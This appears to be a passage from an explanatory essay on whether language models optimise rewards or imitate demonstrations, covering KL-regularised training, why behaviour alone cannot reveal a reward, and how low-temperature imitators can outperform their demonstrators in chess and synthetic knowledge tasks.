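The trained model's answer probabilities still depend on those it had before training, but answers that earn a high reward get more weight. With β = 1, if one answer's reward is 2 points higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 7.4.

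The rewards used in training can conflict with the demonstrations in the prompt. Suppose the prompt shows a chess player who is losing on purpose so that a child can win. A faithful imitator would lose as well. A model whose training rewarded good play might try to win instead, and winning would count as success on a benchmark that measures return. Demonstrations can also outweigh training, as when random demonstrations made a fine-tuned model do worse in the energy task of Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian. Both training and demonstrations still influence the model when rewards are removed from the prompt.

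### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is optimising a reward, because almost any behaviour maximises some reward. This difficulty applies to the evidence from Song and colleagues, which they call a "duck test", meaning that a process that looks and acts like reinforcement learning probably is reinforcement learning.

Take a policy π that gives every action some probability in situation s. Define the reward for each action as r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Now look for the policy q that maximises the expected reward plus an *entropy bonus*, a standard addition in reinforcement learning that pays the agent for keeping its choices varied:

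Σ_a q(a | s) log π(a | s) − Σ_a q(a | s) log q(a | s) = −KL(q ‖ π)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is 0 and only q = π reaches it. In a longer episode, the total is minus the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so following π throughout is again optimal.

For example, demonstrator A picks the safe option with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.1. The rewards are log 0.9 = −0.105 for the safe option and log 0.1 = −2.303 for the risky one. Always picking the safe option gives a reward of −0.105 and no entropy bonus, for a total of −0.105. A's own policy has an average reward of −0.325 and an entropy bonus of 0.325, for a total of 0, which is the highest any policy can reach.

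The same argument applies to a loaded die, which "maximises" the logarithm of its own probabilities. The die doesn't represent a reward or compare possible outcomes, and it wouldn't change its behaviour if the reward changed. The derivation doesn't show whether a language model does any of these things or has a goal. Many rewards also lead to the same behaviour, since adding the same constant to the reward of every action leaves the behaviour unchanged.

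The reward log π is useless for prediction because one has to know the policy before one can write the reward down. A useful hypothesis specifies the reward in advance and predicts what the model will do when circumstances change. For example, researchers can test the hypothesis "The model maximises the number after the word 'reward' in its prompt" by flipping the numbers. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, this hypothesis did not fully explain the model's behaviour. Researchers can reject particular rewards with such experiments, but to find out how a model arrives at its choices, they also need to examine and alter its internal computation.

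### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

Good results are no proof of optimisation, because an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied models trained only to predict experts' choices. Like the Bayesian imitator, a model that samples from its predictions cannot earn more on average than the best expert. (This assumes that every expert is equally likely to appear in every situation.) The result changes if the model favours its most likely choices, which is the effect of a low temperature. At temperature τ,

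p_τ(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

Suppose each demonstrator picks the best of three options 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. At temperature 1, the imitator also picks the best option 60% of the time. This rises to 82% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. At 0, the imitator always picks the most common choice, which is the best option. This is in effect a majority vote, which removes the demonstrators' scattered errors.

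If the demonstrators instead share a bias, so that each picks the same wrong option 60% of the time and the best option only 20%, that vote is always wrong, and the imitator does worse than any of its demonstrators.

A vote can help even with a single demonstrator, if that person usually knows the right answer but makes random mistakes. It can also combine the strengths of specialists. Suppose one expert always chooses correctly in openings and guesses among three moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. Each is right 67% of the time if the two kinds of position are equally common. But in every position, the average of their policies gives the right move a probability of 67% and each wrong move 17%, so the most common move is always right.

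Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training small transformers on records of online games between players below a maximum rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played at a level of roughly 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating. Stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, and the researchers suggest that this left fewer scattered errors to remove. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the low temperature avoided a serious mistake.

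Shared misconceptions are common among people, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model could outperform its demonstrators. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about an invented world, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the voting effect again let the model answer over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0.

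In another set-up, experts wrote more about the subjects they knew. This changes the average itself, because the best-informed expert supplies most of the text on each subject. For two experts a and b, the condition for beating both includes

E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where r is an expert's reward on question x, and g is the probability that this expert is the one who wrote about it. The expert with the better answer has to be the more likely source. The model may then do well even when most people are wrong, provided that they mostly keep quiet. A third possibility is to combine facts that no single expert knew together, which requires the model to generalise.

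All these models learned from their demonstrators through training. A few demonstrations in a prompt rarely show the same situation often enough for a vote, so a prompted model has to draw on similar situations or on its prior. Voting can also remove variation that the policy needs. For example, if a demonstrator fires at random on 30% of steps, an imitator at temperature 0 never fires.

The demonstrations also do not show whether a vote will help. If 60% of the recorded choices fall on one option, that option could be the best one or a popular mistake. To find out, somebody has to know the task or try the options and see which earns more reward.
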